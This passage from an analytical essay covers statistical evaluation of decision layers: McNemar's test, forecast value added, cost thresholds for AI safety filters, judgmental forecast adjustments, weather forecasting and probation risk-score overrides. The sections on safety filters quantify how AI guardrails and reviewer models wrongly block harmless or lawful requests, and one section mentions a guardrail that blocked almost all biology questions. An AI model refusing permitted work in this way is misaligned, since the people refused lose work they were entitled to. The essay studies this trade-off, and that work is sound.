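If a layer were equally likely to correct an answer or spoil one, a value of 3.6 or more would occur in about 6% of tests (p ≈ 0.06). This just misses the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance. It doesn't mean that the layer has a 94% chance of being harmful, or that the layer is harmless. A 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about 61 answers lost to 1 gained. The developer can't be sure that the layer does damage, but a useful improvement is very unlikely, which may be reason enough to remove it. If a test of 20,000 questions gave the same proportions, the statistic would double to 7.2 and p would fall below 0.01.

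The test ignores the 9,750 answers that stayed right or stayed wrong. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which uses the test to compare language models on Yiddish, explains that pairing controls for the difficulty of each item. Without pairing, the developer would compare 9,000 right answers with 8,970 as if they came from two separate sets of questions. The p-value would be about 0.48, and the developer would probably conclude that the layer had no effect on accuracy.

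Some researchers use a slightly more cautious formula. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which in this example gives 3.36 and a p-value of about 0.07. The choice of method matters more when few answers change. A layer that breaks 8 answers and fixes 2 also scores 3.6 on the simple formula, but an exact calculation, which treats the ten changes like tosses of a fair coin, gives a p-value of about 0.11. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual large-sample approximations estimate uncertainty poorly on small test sets.

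McNemar's test also assumes that the cases are independent. Vaccarino and colleagues' 2,400 planning translations came from 300 problems, so each problem appears eight times. If a layer mishandles one problem, it will probably do so in several of the eight translations, and counting these as separate pieces of evidence would overstate the certainty of the result. Similarly, the test set in *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents each operation in four versions, so they kept the four together in their paired analysis.

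Tests of agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, also need a second run without the layer to show how many results change by chance. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, tested a layer that compares each action of a customer-service agent, such as a refund, with formal rules. They ran each task once with the layer and once without. Both the agent and the simulated customer behaved partly at random, so the two runs could differ before the layer had blocked anything. Some tasks that the layer appears to have fixed or broken would therefore also have changed in a second run without it.

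### Forecast value added

A sales forecast is almost never exactly right, so a developer can't sort forecasts into right and wrong. *Forecast value added* measures the reduction in error instead:

forecast value added = error of the system forecast − error of the final forecast

For the lemonade forecast in the first section, the planner cut the error from 80 crates to 20, so the value added was 60 crates. Gilliland (2013), in *FVA*, applies the idea to every step of a company's forecasting, including the software itself. The analysis needs the system forecast, the final forecast and the actual sales for each product and period, which for 100 products over 52 weeks makes 5,200 records. His example uses the *mean absolute percentage error*, the average size of the error as a percentage of actual sales:

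| Step | Average error | Value added by the step |
|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast (same sales as last period) | 50% | |
| Statistical forecast from the software | 40% | 10 points |
| Final forecast after managers' changes | 42% | −2 points |

The final forecast is 8 points better than the naive one. A company that compared only those two would think its whole process was working, even though the managers had lost some of the accuracy the software had added.

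Counting the forecasts that improved can mislead because it ignores how much each error changed. If a planner improves nine forecasts by 10 crates each and worsens a tenth by 200, nine of the ten adjustments helped, but the total error rose by 110 crates. Averages can also hide poor results for individual products. Gilliland describes how the manufacturer Newell Rubbermaid plotted value added by product and found that the statistical forecast beat the naive one by 5 points on average but did considerably worse for many products. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts and found that people's adjustments typically helped for only just over half of the products.

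### When does blocking pay?

Errors also differ in cost when the layer is a safety filter. Blocking a harmless recipe wastes a minute of someone's time, while letting through a working plan for a fraud could cost someone their savings. Let *H* be the extra cost of letting a harmful request through instead of blocking it, and *B* the extra cost of blocking a harmless request instead of answering it. If the probability that a request is harmful is *p*, blocking saves *pH* on average and costs (1 − *p*)*B*. It pays when *pH* is larger than (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as

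*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If missing a harmful request is 50 times as bad as wrongly blocking a harmless one, blocking is the better choice when the probability that a request is harmful is above 1/51, or about 2%. If it is five times as bad, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%. Both thresholds are below 50%, so in both cases the filter should block some requests that are probably harmless.

The rule is a special case of a result in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which includes an example about credit cards. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Approving a payment earns the bank 2% of its value if it is legitimate and loses the full value if it is fraudulent. For a payment of $1,000, *H* is $1,020 and *B* is $40, so the bank should refuse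 once the probability of fraud exceeds 3.8%. For a payment of $50, *H* is $70 and *B* is $21, so the break-even probability is 23%. A single threshold for all payments would therefore be wrong for most of them. *Removable Defects* (2026) similarly describes the threshold as an economic quantity rather than an engineering constant.

### Why most blocks can be mistaken

In the first section's example, 2% of requests were harmful and about three in four flags were mistaken. The share of mistaken flags grows when harmful requests are rarer. Take a filter that catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It screens one million requests, of which 0.1% are harmful:

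| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 blocks (8.7%) are correct. Whether the filter is worth having depends on how bad a missed harm (*H*) is compared with a wrongful block (*B*). If *H* = 50*B*, the correct blocks prevent 47,500*B* of harm and the mistaken ones cause 9,990*B*, so the filter is clearly worth having. If *H* = 5*B*, the correct blocks prevent only 4,750*B*, and the filter does more harm than good. The benefit and the harm are equal when *H* is about 10.5*B*.

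By contrast, if a test set had equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, about 99% of the same filter's blocks would be correct. *SITO* (2026), which tested a commercial safety filter in English, Ukrainian and a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian, therefore recalculates the share of correct flags for traffic in which 1%, 5% or 10% of cases are harmful. *HALLMARK* (2026) found an extreme case among tools that look for invented references in scientific papers. If 2% of references are invented, about 24 of every 25 references that GPT-5.1 flags are genuine.

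Lowering the false-positive rate usually helps more than catching the last few harmful requests. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) calculates that, at the same 0.1% base rate, a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly intervenes in 0.1% of harmless interactions would be right in 47.4% of its interventions. That defence misses twice as many attacks as the filter in the table but makes a tenth as many mistaken blocks.

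The 8.7% is an average over all blocks, and a developer can often get a better result by blocking only the requests most likely to be harmful. This can make a filter worth using even when blocking everything it flags is not worthwhile. Suppose the filter gives each request a risk score, and 5,940 of the 10,940 blocked requests have low scores. Only 50 of those are harmful, or 0.8%. Letting them through would improve the result even if *H* = 50*B*, because the break-even probability is then 2%. The remaining 5,000 blocks contain 900 harmful requests, or 18%, so they are worth keeping even if *H* = 5*B*.

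The calculation so far assumes that every harmful request would have succeeded without the filter. But models refuse many such requests themselves, and Karne found that filters tend to flag the same ones. If the model would have refused 80% of the 950 harmful requests that the filter caught, the filter prevented 190 harms. It would then break even only if a missed harm were about 53 times as bad as a wrongful block, so it would no longer be worth using at *H* = 50*B*, where it was easily worthwhile before. Zhang and colleagues showed how much the share of requests the model would have refused can vary, so developers need to score the model's unfiltered output as well as the filter's verdict.

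### Who decides what the errors cost?

Every threshold implies a ratio of *H* to *B*. A developer who blocks requests at a 2% probability of harm is treating a missed harm as 49 times as bad as a wrongful block. The developer usually chooses the threshold, but most of the harm from errors falls on other people. A user might lose an afternoon to a wrongful block, and a missed harm might be a scam whose victim has never used the product. A company that considered only its own losses would count lost customers and bad publicity and might leave out both of these people. A regulator might choose a different ratio. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses the example of a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one.

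Jing and colleagues point out that users who are repeatedly refused may switch the guardrail off or give the agent broader permissions, which removes the protection altogether. *B* should include this easily overlooked risk. *B* also depends on what the user gets instead of an answer. A fallback to a slightly weaker model makes little difference to most users, but a refusal in the middle of a long task may waste all the work before it.

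Developers can avoid some of the argument by publishing counts of each outcome and letting others weigh them. Jing and colleagues tested language models that review requests for access to files and other resources. Adding a second reviewer to the best one removed one wrong approval and rejected 171 lawful requests that the first reviewer had allowed. The second reviewer is therefore worth having only if one wrong approval does more damage than 171 wrongful refusals. That might be true for missile launch codes but is unlikely to be for expense reports. *AgentGuard* (2026), which describes a guardrail for coding agents, gives the counts for 300 runs. Three human reviewers found that the guardrail made 129 runs safer and 7 less safe, and that 55 runs lost some harmless work that the agent could have completed. Given these figures, a bank and a hobbyist could reach different decisions about whether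 to use the guardrail.

### Results by subject and user group

An average can hide gains in one subject and losses in another. With Sankar and colleagues' rule-checking layer, the share of tasks that agents completed fell by 1.8 percentage points overall, but it fell by 7.9 points in retail and rose by about 2.5 for airlines and telecoms. Relying only on the average might lead an airline to reject a layer that would have helped it, or a shop to accept one that would lose it a lot of business.

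A filter's error rate can also depend on how people write. *Not Safe for All* (2026) rewrote prompts for image generators in several dialects of English while keeping their meaning. One text filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. The rate for Jamaican English was lower than for standard American English. Such gaps affect whether the filter is worthwhile. In the base-rate example, a group with a false-positive rate of 3% instead of 1% would have about 32 wrongful blocks for each harmful request caught, instead of 10.5. If *H* = 20*B*, the filter would benefit most users but be a net loss for that group.

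A gap in error rates between groups may reflect differences in the test items. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), a model used as a filter wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of the 13 mistakes involved slurs that members of the group use among themselves, and the test included such sentences only for some groups. The gap shrank towards zero when the sentences compared were identical except for the group's name. People whose posts the filter removes are still worse off, but the remedy is to train it on reclaimed slurs rather than to correct a general bias.

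Small groups also produce gaps by chance. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) simulated filters with a true error rate of 10% in every language and calculated that, with ten groups of 100 cases each, the best and worst results would still differ by about 9 points on average. A developer who tests 20 groups separately at the 5% level should expect one false alarm even if the layer affects none of them. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and found that claims about their ranking held up only after accounting for both pairing and the number of comparisons. The developer can reduce the problem by choosing the most important groups before the test and collecting enough cases from each.

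## When do people improve statistical forecasts by adjusting them?

A person can beat a formula by knowing a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example in the 1950s. Suppose a formula based on a professor's age, subject and personality puts the chance that he will go to the cinema tonight at 90%. Anyone who then hears from his doctor that he has just broken his leg should lower that estimate.

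The broken leg justifies an override because it outweighs everything in the formula, and the formula could hardly have included it. Too few professors break a leg in any given week for a statistician to estimate the effect from past data. But the example doesn't show how often people know such facts, or whether they can tell them apart from facts that only seem decisive. A planner who adjusts the forecast for every rumour may do worse than one who never adjusts it. Much of the evidence comes from companies that forecast their sales, because many of them keep records of the software's forecast, the planner's final forecast and the eventual sales.

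### Adjustments at four companies

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. An earlier article for managers, Fildes and Goodwin's *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007), describes the companies as a national retailer, a food company, a maker of cleaning products and a subsidiary of an American drug company, all based in Britain. On average, forecasters adjusted 75% of the software's forecasts, but that average must give the retailer little weight, because its four forecasters adjusted only about 8%. They produced more than 26,000 forecasts a week, so each of them still made about 500 changes a week. The food company's forecasters adjusted 91%, and the drug company spent about 80 person-hours a month in meetings to review forecasts.

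Outside the retailer, the adjustments improved accuracy modestly, cutting the mean absolute percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Downward adjustments helped far more than upward ones.

More than a third of the upward adjustments at these three companies went in the wrong direction. For example, if the software forecasts sales of 600 units, the planner raises this to 650, and the company sells 580, the adjustment increases the error from 20 units to 70. Fildes and Goodwin calculated that if the forecasters had been allowed to make only downward adjustments, the improvement would have been more than 20 points instead of 3.6.

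The 20 points may partly reflect how they measured errors. If a company forecasts 300 units and sells 100, the percentage error is 200%. If it forecasts 100 and sells 300, the error is only 67%, although both forecasts miss by 200 units. Percentage errors therefore count more heavily against forecasts that are too high, which upward adjustments tend to produce. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, showed that many common error measures are unsuitable for judging adjustments to sales forecasts. Upward adjustments still clearly did worse, though exactly how much worse is uncertain. They also did worse on the median error, which a few extreme cases can't distort, and the count of wrong-direction adjustments doesn't depend on an error measure.

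Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin, in *Do ‘big losses’ in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts’ behaviour?*, propose a simple way to grade a single adjustment:

β = (final forecast − software's forecast) / (actual sales − software's forecast)

A β of 1 is a perfect adjustment, and anything between 0 and 2 improves the forecast. A negative value means the planner adjusted in the wrong direction, and a value above 2 means the planner overshot so far that the original forecast was closer. In the lemonade example from the first section, the planner added 100 crates when the software's forecast was 80 too low, so β is 100/80, or 1.25, which means the planner overshot but still improved the forecast.

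The formula also implies that if small adjustments often did damage, planners must often have guessed the direction wrong. A small change in the right direction almost always helps a little, because it can overshoot badly only if the software's forecast was already nearly exact.

### Why planners adjust too much

Fildes and Goodwin think large adjustments did better because they take courage to make. A planner who doubles a forecast will have to justify it, so they probably have solid information, such as a confirmed order or a coming promotion. A change of 2% needs no such justification, and some planners seemed to make small changes mainly to show that they were doing their job. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts they discuss early, and approve the later ones unchanged as they tire.

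They attribute the poor upward adjustments to optimism. Planners who estimate the effect of a promotion hear from colleagues in sales and marketing, who have good reason to be enthusiastic about it. When planners lower a forecast, they seem to be more realistic.

Planners also found explanations for movements in sales that were probably random, and being able to explain past movements would lead them to expect that they could predict future ones. For example, they concluded that sales had risen before a price increase because customers were stocking up, and that sales had not risen before the previous year's increase because high interest rates had held customers back.

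Petropoulos and colleagues list four common reasons for adjusting a forecast. Planners allow for special events, match the forecast to targets set by senior managers, want to feel that the forecast is theirs, or see patterns in random variation. Only special events resemble Meehl's broken leg, because the other three reasons add no new fact about what customers will buy.

A poor starting forecast can make adjustments look better than they are. Some of the companies fitted their software to only the last six months of sales, which is often too little to detect a seasonal pattern. A planner who then raises the December forecast gets credit for an increase the software could have predicted with more data.

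The retailer's results looked much worse than the others'. Upward adjustments there raised the average error from 32% to 65%. The forecasters were often estimating how much stock the shops would need to avoid running out, which is higher than the most likely sales, so even a sensible estimate would look like a bad forecast when compared with actual sales. The retailer still had a problem, because it called these figures forecasts and other managers could easily take them for predictions of sales.

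Telling forecasters to ignore stock targets may not be enough. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which people raised their forecasts when they knew the company's target for keeping goods in stock, even after clear instructions to predict only the most likely demand. In the paper's own experiment, the 313 participants, most of them experienced forecasters, were especially prone to forecast too much when a high stock target coincided with a promotion.

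### Do planners know something the software doesn't?

Fildes and colleagues analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments improved accuracy for only just over half of products. The analysis confirmed that upward adjustments were more likely to do harm and that downward ones usually helped, especially when they were large. Fahimnia and colleagues, citing a 2023 draft of the analysis, report that the figure for improved accuracy ranged from 16.5% in one dataset to 84.4% in another. A company therefore can't use the overall average to decide whether its own planners should spend time adjusting forecasts.

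Fildes and colleagues also found little evidence that planners had used relevant information missing from the software. Planners seemed instead to react to irrelevant or uninformative cues. These included the software's current forecast, the last error and the last adjustment, according to passages from the draft quoted in Doherty's *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added* (2024). A planner who had adjusted a product's forecast once tended to adjust it again, mostly in the same direction.

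This is evidence against the idea that most adjustments respond to broken legs, but it isn't conclusive. None of the datasets recorded why planners made their changes, so the researchers had to infer what planners knew from the pattern of adjustments and sales. They could have missed some well-founded changes among the many poor ones.

### An experiment that measured profit

Studies can compare the accuracy of the statistical and adjusted forecasts for every product, because both are on record. Profit is harder to compare, because a shop holds only one level of stock and nobody can observe what it would have earned by following the other forecast. Measuring how adjustments affect profit requires an experiment in which people are allowed to change the forecasts for some products but not others.

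*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports an experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele compared two groups among 17,476 products. For one group, an inventory algorithm used the software's forecasts unchanged. For the other, the chain's 24 merchants could override a forecast before the algorithm used it. The two groups had similar margins, stock levels and suppliers beforehand. Allowing overrides raised profit by 4.92% on average.

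The overrides did not help equally everywhere. The table gives the average squared forecast error, adjusted for the number of shops involved:

| Products | Without overrides | With overrides | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-margin half | 2.55 | 1.81 | −29% |
| Low-margin half | 2.18 | 2.69 | +23% (could be chance) |
| Growth stage | 5.98 | 2.35 | −61% |
| Established | 2.26 | 2.25 | Almost none |

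Growth-stage products, whose sales are still rising, have little sales history, so merchants plausibly know more about them than the software can learn from past data. But these products made up only 3% of the range. For established products, merchants reduced the error on high-margin parts and may have increased it on low-margin ones. Kesavan and colleagues attribute this difference to motivation, since merchants have more reason to take care over high-margin parts.

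Profit gains from the overrides followed a similar pattern. The tenth of products with the highest gross margins accounted for 66% of the total gain, and the top two tenths accounted for 97%. This is less surprising given that the top two tenths also brought in 83% of the gross margin. But in three of the lower tenths, overrides reduced profit by more than chance would easily explain. Among established products, the merchants overrode the forecast almost as often for low-margin parts, where they had less to offer, as for high-margin ones (79% versus 82%).

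On these figures, allowing overrides only for the top 30% of products would have increased the extra profit by about 7% compared with allowing them for all products, and merchants would not have had to review the other 70%. A company should test such a rule on new data before relying on it, because this cut-off was chosen after the results were known.

Kesavan and colleagues also give a formula that can test for private information of the broken-leg kind. Let *e* be the software's error (its forecast minus actual demand) and *a* the merchant's change to the forecast. The final error is then *e* + *a*, and its variance, which measures how widely the errors scatter, is

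var(*e* + *a*) = var(*e*) + var(*a*) + 2 cov(*e*, *a*).

The merchants' changes add variance of their own, var(*a*). They reduce the total variance only if they offset the software's errors strongly enough to bring the covariance between the two below −½ var(*a*). So merchants who know something useful can still make the forecasts worse if they also make enough arbitrary changes. At the spare-parts chain, var(*a*) was 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065, well below the threshold of −1,181. The changes therefore lowered the variance by 2 × 2,065 − 2,361, or about 1,770. On average, the merchants raised forecasts by only 0.32, so they were not simply correcting a constant bias in the software. They must have known things about particular products that the software did not take into account.

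An earlier experiment, also at a car-parts retailer, had the opposite overall result. According to *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020), overrides significantly reduced the profitability of a data-driven tool's decisions. Merchants did better than the tool only on growth-stage products. In that experiment they overrode the tool's decisions, whereas in the later one they changed a forecast and the algorithm worked out the stock. The results might differ because merchants can be good at judging how many brake pads will sell but bad at weighing the cost of storing them against the cost of running out. Both experiments suggest that people should be allowed to override forecasts for new products.

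### Is accuracy the wrong goal?

Doherty argues that companies should not use forecast value added, the measure of improved accuracy described in the previous section, as an ongoing management tool, because they want profit and a more accurate forecast may not produce any. He works for Lokad, a supply chain optimisation company that takes the financial approach he recommends, but his argument can be checked against the spare-parts experiment.

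Overrides raised profit on high-margin established products and made no measurable difference on low-margin ones. They did not change the average error across established products, so an analyst who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that merchants were wasting their time. Doherty is right that average accuracy can mislead, but accuracy and profit moved together on the high-margin products, where most of the money was. A company that weighted each error by the product's margin would probably have reached the right decision without an experiment.

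The experiment does not support Doherty's further claim that forecasting should be automated. Doherty cites a contest in forecasting Walmart's sales in which machine-learning methods took the top 50 places. But the contest compared models with each other, not with planners who knew that a competitor was about to close or that a promotion was coming.

Doherty also objects that forecast value added can't distinguish insight from luck. If marketing staff raise a forecast because of a new slogan and sales then rise, the cause may have been something else. This is correct for a single forecast, but over thousands of forecasts random changes would add error overall. A lasting improvement is therefore evidence that people are contributing information, even if some of their stated reasons are wrong. A company still needs to know the reasons for the improvement to predict whether it will continue.

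Doherty's warning about incentives is harder to answer. If a company judges its departments by the value they add, each has a motive to change forecasts that were already fine. He accepts that a one-off analysis is useful for showing overconfident planners how much harm their changes do.

### Weather forecasters and better models

Weather services have compared people's forecasts with models' forecasts for decades. The usual benchmark in the United States is *model output statistics*, or MOS. These are equations fitted to past data that turn a weather model's output into a local forecast and correct the model's usual errors. National Weather Service forecasters see the MOS forecast and decide whether to change it.

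Baars, Mass and Albright, in *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics*, compared official forecasts with four versions of MOS at 30 places between July and November 2003. The forecasters' temperatures were off by 2.35°F on average, which was better than all four versions, whose errors ranged from 2.56°F to 2.68°F. But a simple average of the four versions' forecasts was off by 2.29°F. The difference of 0.06°F is too small to notice, but the average needs no forecaster. The average also beat the forecasters on days when the temperature had jumped or dropped by at least 10°F, when human judgement might be expected to help most.

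Baars and Mass then extended the comparison to a full year at 29 places. *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Compared to Operational, Consensus, and Weighted* reports that the average matched or beat the forecasters almost everywhere, and that giving more weight to the versions with better records improved it further. Forecasters did best, relative to MOS, on the first day of the forecast and when temperatures were far from normal for the season. The result about unusual temperatures is compatible with the earlier one, because a sharp day-to-day change may only bring the temperature back to normal.

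The forecasters' lead over MOS had been shrinking for some time. Ruth, Glahn and colleagues reviewed three decades of forecasts in *The Performance of MOS in the Digital Age* (2009) and found that MOS had become almost as accurate as local forecasters one and two days ahead. For daytime temperatures up to three days ahead, some offices in the central plains improved on MOS by as much as 26%, while some in the mountainous West did up to 31% worse. The western comparison is somewhat unfair to the forecasters, because their official forecast describes a square 5 km across, whereas MOS predicts the reading at the weather station used to check both.

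Whether people still add anything depends heavily on what they are compared with. Novak, Bailey and colleagues, in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, studied a national forecasting centre. The table shows how its forecasters did against increasingly good automated forecasts:

| What they forecast | Compared with | Forecasters' performance |
|---|---|---|
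| An inch or more of rain the next day | Two American models | 20–40% better |
| An inch or more of rain the next day | The main European model | 5–15% better |
| An inch or more of rain the next day | A corrected blend of many models | No significant difference in 2012 |
| Maximum temperature, 5–7 days ahead | The corrected average of many European model runs | Significantly worse in 2012 |

For rain, the forecasters' lead over the raw American models did not shrink as those models improved. Novak and colleagues estimated that one of the models would need about 13 years to reach the forecasters' current accuracy, and a similar calculation for 2001 had given 14 years. Forecasters start from the models' output, so better models also improve their forecasts. Forecasters lost their advantage when software began to blend models and correct the models' systematic errors, which forecasters had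 previously done by judgement. By 2016, the Weather Service had a blend for the whole country. Huntemann, Plumb and Ruth (2017) found its temperature forecasts about as accurate as the official ones.

Hurricane forecasters kept their lead over models for longer. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues' *Forecast Verification Report* (2026) found that the National Hurricane Center predicted storm paths in the 2025 Atlantic season better than nearly all models, including the usually reliable blends. The exception was an AI model from Google DeepMind, which was slightly better from 12 to 72 hours ahead. The gap widened in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported that, up to early September, the DeepMind model had beaten the official track forecasts across the Atlantic and Pacific by as much as 30% at five days.

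The Hurricane Center has used the DeepMind model in preparing its own forecasts since 2025, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026). Its official forecasts were therefore less accurate than one of their inputs. This is partly because forecasters deliberately change the official track gradually, accepting some loss of accuracy. A model's predicted track can swing back and forth every six hours, but officials can't order an evacuation, cancel it and order it again. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, the DeepMind model had the smallest errors overall, but its track jumped about at first, while the official forecast moved steadily east. It is unclear how much of the 30% gap comes from this caution.

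People still seem to help most in rare and dangerous cases. In 2025 the Hurricane Center was better than the models at predicting when a storm would suddenly strengthen. Novak and colleagues found that when forecasters changed a MOS temperature by more than 8°F, which was rare, they reduced the error by about 15% on average, compared with about 5% for small changes. This resembles Meehl's case, where the forecaster recognises something unusual that the equations handle badly. However, MOS was not the best automated forecast available, and a better one might have made some of those corrections itself.

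### Remedies for poor adjustments

The best-supported remedy is to correct people's adjustments statistically. Fildes and colleagues developed models for this in their 2009 paper, and in the later analysis of 147,000 forecasts, a correction procedure made the adjusted forecasts more accurate.

As a simple example, suppose a company's records show that when planners raise a forecast by 100 crates, sales exceed the software's forecast by only 40 on average. The company could then apply 40% of each upward change and estimate a separate percentage for downward changes. This keeps the planners' knowledge in the forecast while correcting for their usual exaggeration.

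Such a correction helps little where people already adjust well. In the spare-parts figures, the best share of each change to apply would have been 87% (2,065/2,361). Using it would have reduced the error variance by about 1,806 instead of 1,768, only 2% more. Also, if planners learn that the system will cut their changes by more than half, they may start asking for changes twice as large, so the company would have to keep re-estimating the percentage.

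Fildes and Goodwin advise planners not to make small changes. This would save a lot of time, but the evidence that it would improve accuracy is indirect, because they compared small adjustments with large ones and did not test a ban. A small change can't do much damage to any one forecast. Planners might also inflate a change to meet a minimum size. The rule would not suit every field, since weather forecasters improved MOS temperature forecasts by making small changes.

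Banning upward adjustments would have helped the three non-retail companies, at least by the percentage measure, but Fildes and Goodwin consider a ban unrealistic for most firms. A shop that could not raise its forecast before a big promotion would run out of stock. Even avoiding half of the upward changes made in the wrong direction would have improved accuracy by 7 points.

Other remedies change how people contribute. In *integrative judgment learning*, the planner's judgement becomes an input to the statistical model, which weights it based on past results. *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting* (Van Hove, 2024) cites research by Brau and colleagues in which this method beat ordinary adjustment in the laboratory and, in most cases, in real companies.

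A company can also require forecasters to break their forecasts down by source of demand. According to the American Accounting Association's *The Folly of Forecasting*, this made forecasts in a manufacturing setting more accurate and less optimistic. One likely reason is that a hopeful guess is easier to spot when it is tied to a named customer than when it is part of a total.

Weather forecasters have tried to become more selective about their adjustments. Novak and colleagues recommend that they start from the best automated forecast, change it only when they are confident, and find out quickly whether the change helped. The Weather Prediction Center's lead over the European model in forecasting rain nearly doubled in five years. Novak and colleagues credit this approach, but they rely on experience rather than an experiment, and the centre's access to better models may also have contributed.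 Mass (2018) describes how some private weather companies go further by combining many models automatically and having a few people supervise the result and step in when necessary.

Most of these remedies would work better if planners wrote down why they made each change. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey of 149 forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. With these records, a company could check whether adjustments made for promotions improved its forecasts and those made because "the trend looks wrong" did not, and then allow only the kinds that helped.

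## Do overrides of risk scores and hiring tests improve decisions?

Probation officers, judges and hiring managers often receive a statistical score that they may override. In most studies, their overrides made predictions worse on average. Many planners' adjustments to sales forecasts also made the forecasts less accurate. But a minority of officials did better than the score, and child-welfare staff resisted some scores that a computer had miscalculated.

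### From a score to a recommendation

A risk score is a prediction, and someone has to decide what should happen at each score. US federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) to estimate how likely a person on supervision is to reoffend. They rate the person on 15 factors, such as criminal history, work and drug use, for a total between 0 and 18. Fixed cut-offs turn the total into a risk level: low (0 to 5), low/moderate (6 to 9), moderate (10 to 12) or high (13 or more). The level guides how closely the officer supervises the person.

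An official may disagree with either the prediction or the cut-off. Suppose a bail algorithm recommends detention only for defendants with the top score of 6. A judge who also detains everyone with a 5 may accept the algorithm's ranking but want to take fewer risks. A judge who detains someone with a 2 and releases someone with a 6 is claiming to predict better than the algorithm for those two people. An evaluation has to separate these two kinds of disagreement, because a strict judge will see fewer new crimes than a lenient one even with no skill at prediction.

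Overrides also differ in what triggers them. An official makes a *discretionary override* when they disagree with the score in a particular case, while a *policy override* follows a written rule that changes the result for a whole class of cases, whatever their scores. The PCRA policy names four such classes: people convicted of sex offences, persistently violent people, people with severe mental illness, and young people with long criminal records. Officers may override for other reasons if they justify it in writing, and a supervisor must approve every override.

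The lender's bankruptcy rule in the first section is also a policy override. Policy overrides are the closest precedent for guardrails that block a whole subject, such as the one that blocked almost all biology questions when Anthropic launched Fable 5.

### Overrides of the federal risk score

Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, followed 58,524 people for a year after their first PCRA assessment. Officers overrode 9.4% of the levels, and about 98% of those overrides raised the level. If the officers had spotted dangers that the score missed, the people they moved up should have had more new arrests than others with the same original level. The table shows the share of people with a new arrest within a year:

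| Original level | Officer left the level unchanged | Officer raised it to high |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| Moderate | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| High | 32.0% | |

People whose risk level officers raised from low to high were no more likely to be arrested again than other low-risk people. Their rearrest rate was about an eighth of that for people with high scores.

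Closer supervision could have hidden a real difference in risk. Officers made 3.1 contacts a month for people they had moved from low to high, compared with 1.1 for those they left at low, and the extra attention may have prevented some crimes. But low-risk people had similar arrest rates, between 3.6% and 4.8%, whether officers raised them by one, two or three levels. To hide a difference, supervision would have had to offset the extra risk almost exactly in each group.

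A larger study separated the kinds of override. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, followed 259,571 people for two years, during which officers overrode 10.6% of the levels. They measured predictive accuracy with the *AUC*. To understand this number, pick at random one person who had a new arrest and one who did not. The AUC is the chance that the first has the higher risk level, with a tie counting as half. A perfect tool scores 1, and a coin toss scores 0.5. The figures below cover only the people whose levels officers changed:

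| Type of override | Number | Share that raised the level | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: sex offence | 12,321 | Over 99.9% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Policy: other | 1,931 | 99.9% | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 98% | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All | 27,480 | 99% | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The sex-offence policy removed nearly all of the score's predictive value because officers put 93% of these people at the high level. A level shared by almost everyone can't separate those who will reoffend from those who won't. The original levels did separate them, with new-arrest rates rising from 6.5% for low to 16.2% for low/moderate and 25.0% for moderate.

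A low AUC within one group doesn't prove that a policy is wrong. If people convicted of sex offences had all been far more dangerous than their scores implied, moving them to the top would have improved the ranking of the whole caseload, even though it erased the differences among them. But only 13.6% of them had a new arrest within two years, compared with 18.9% of everyone in the study. Similarly, a guardrail that blocks a whole subject can't separate harmful from harmless requests within that subject, so it improves the prediction of harm only if those requests are, as a group, riskier than the system would otherwise assume.

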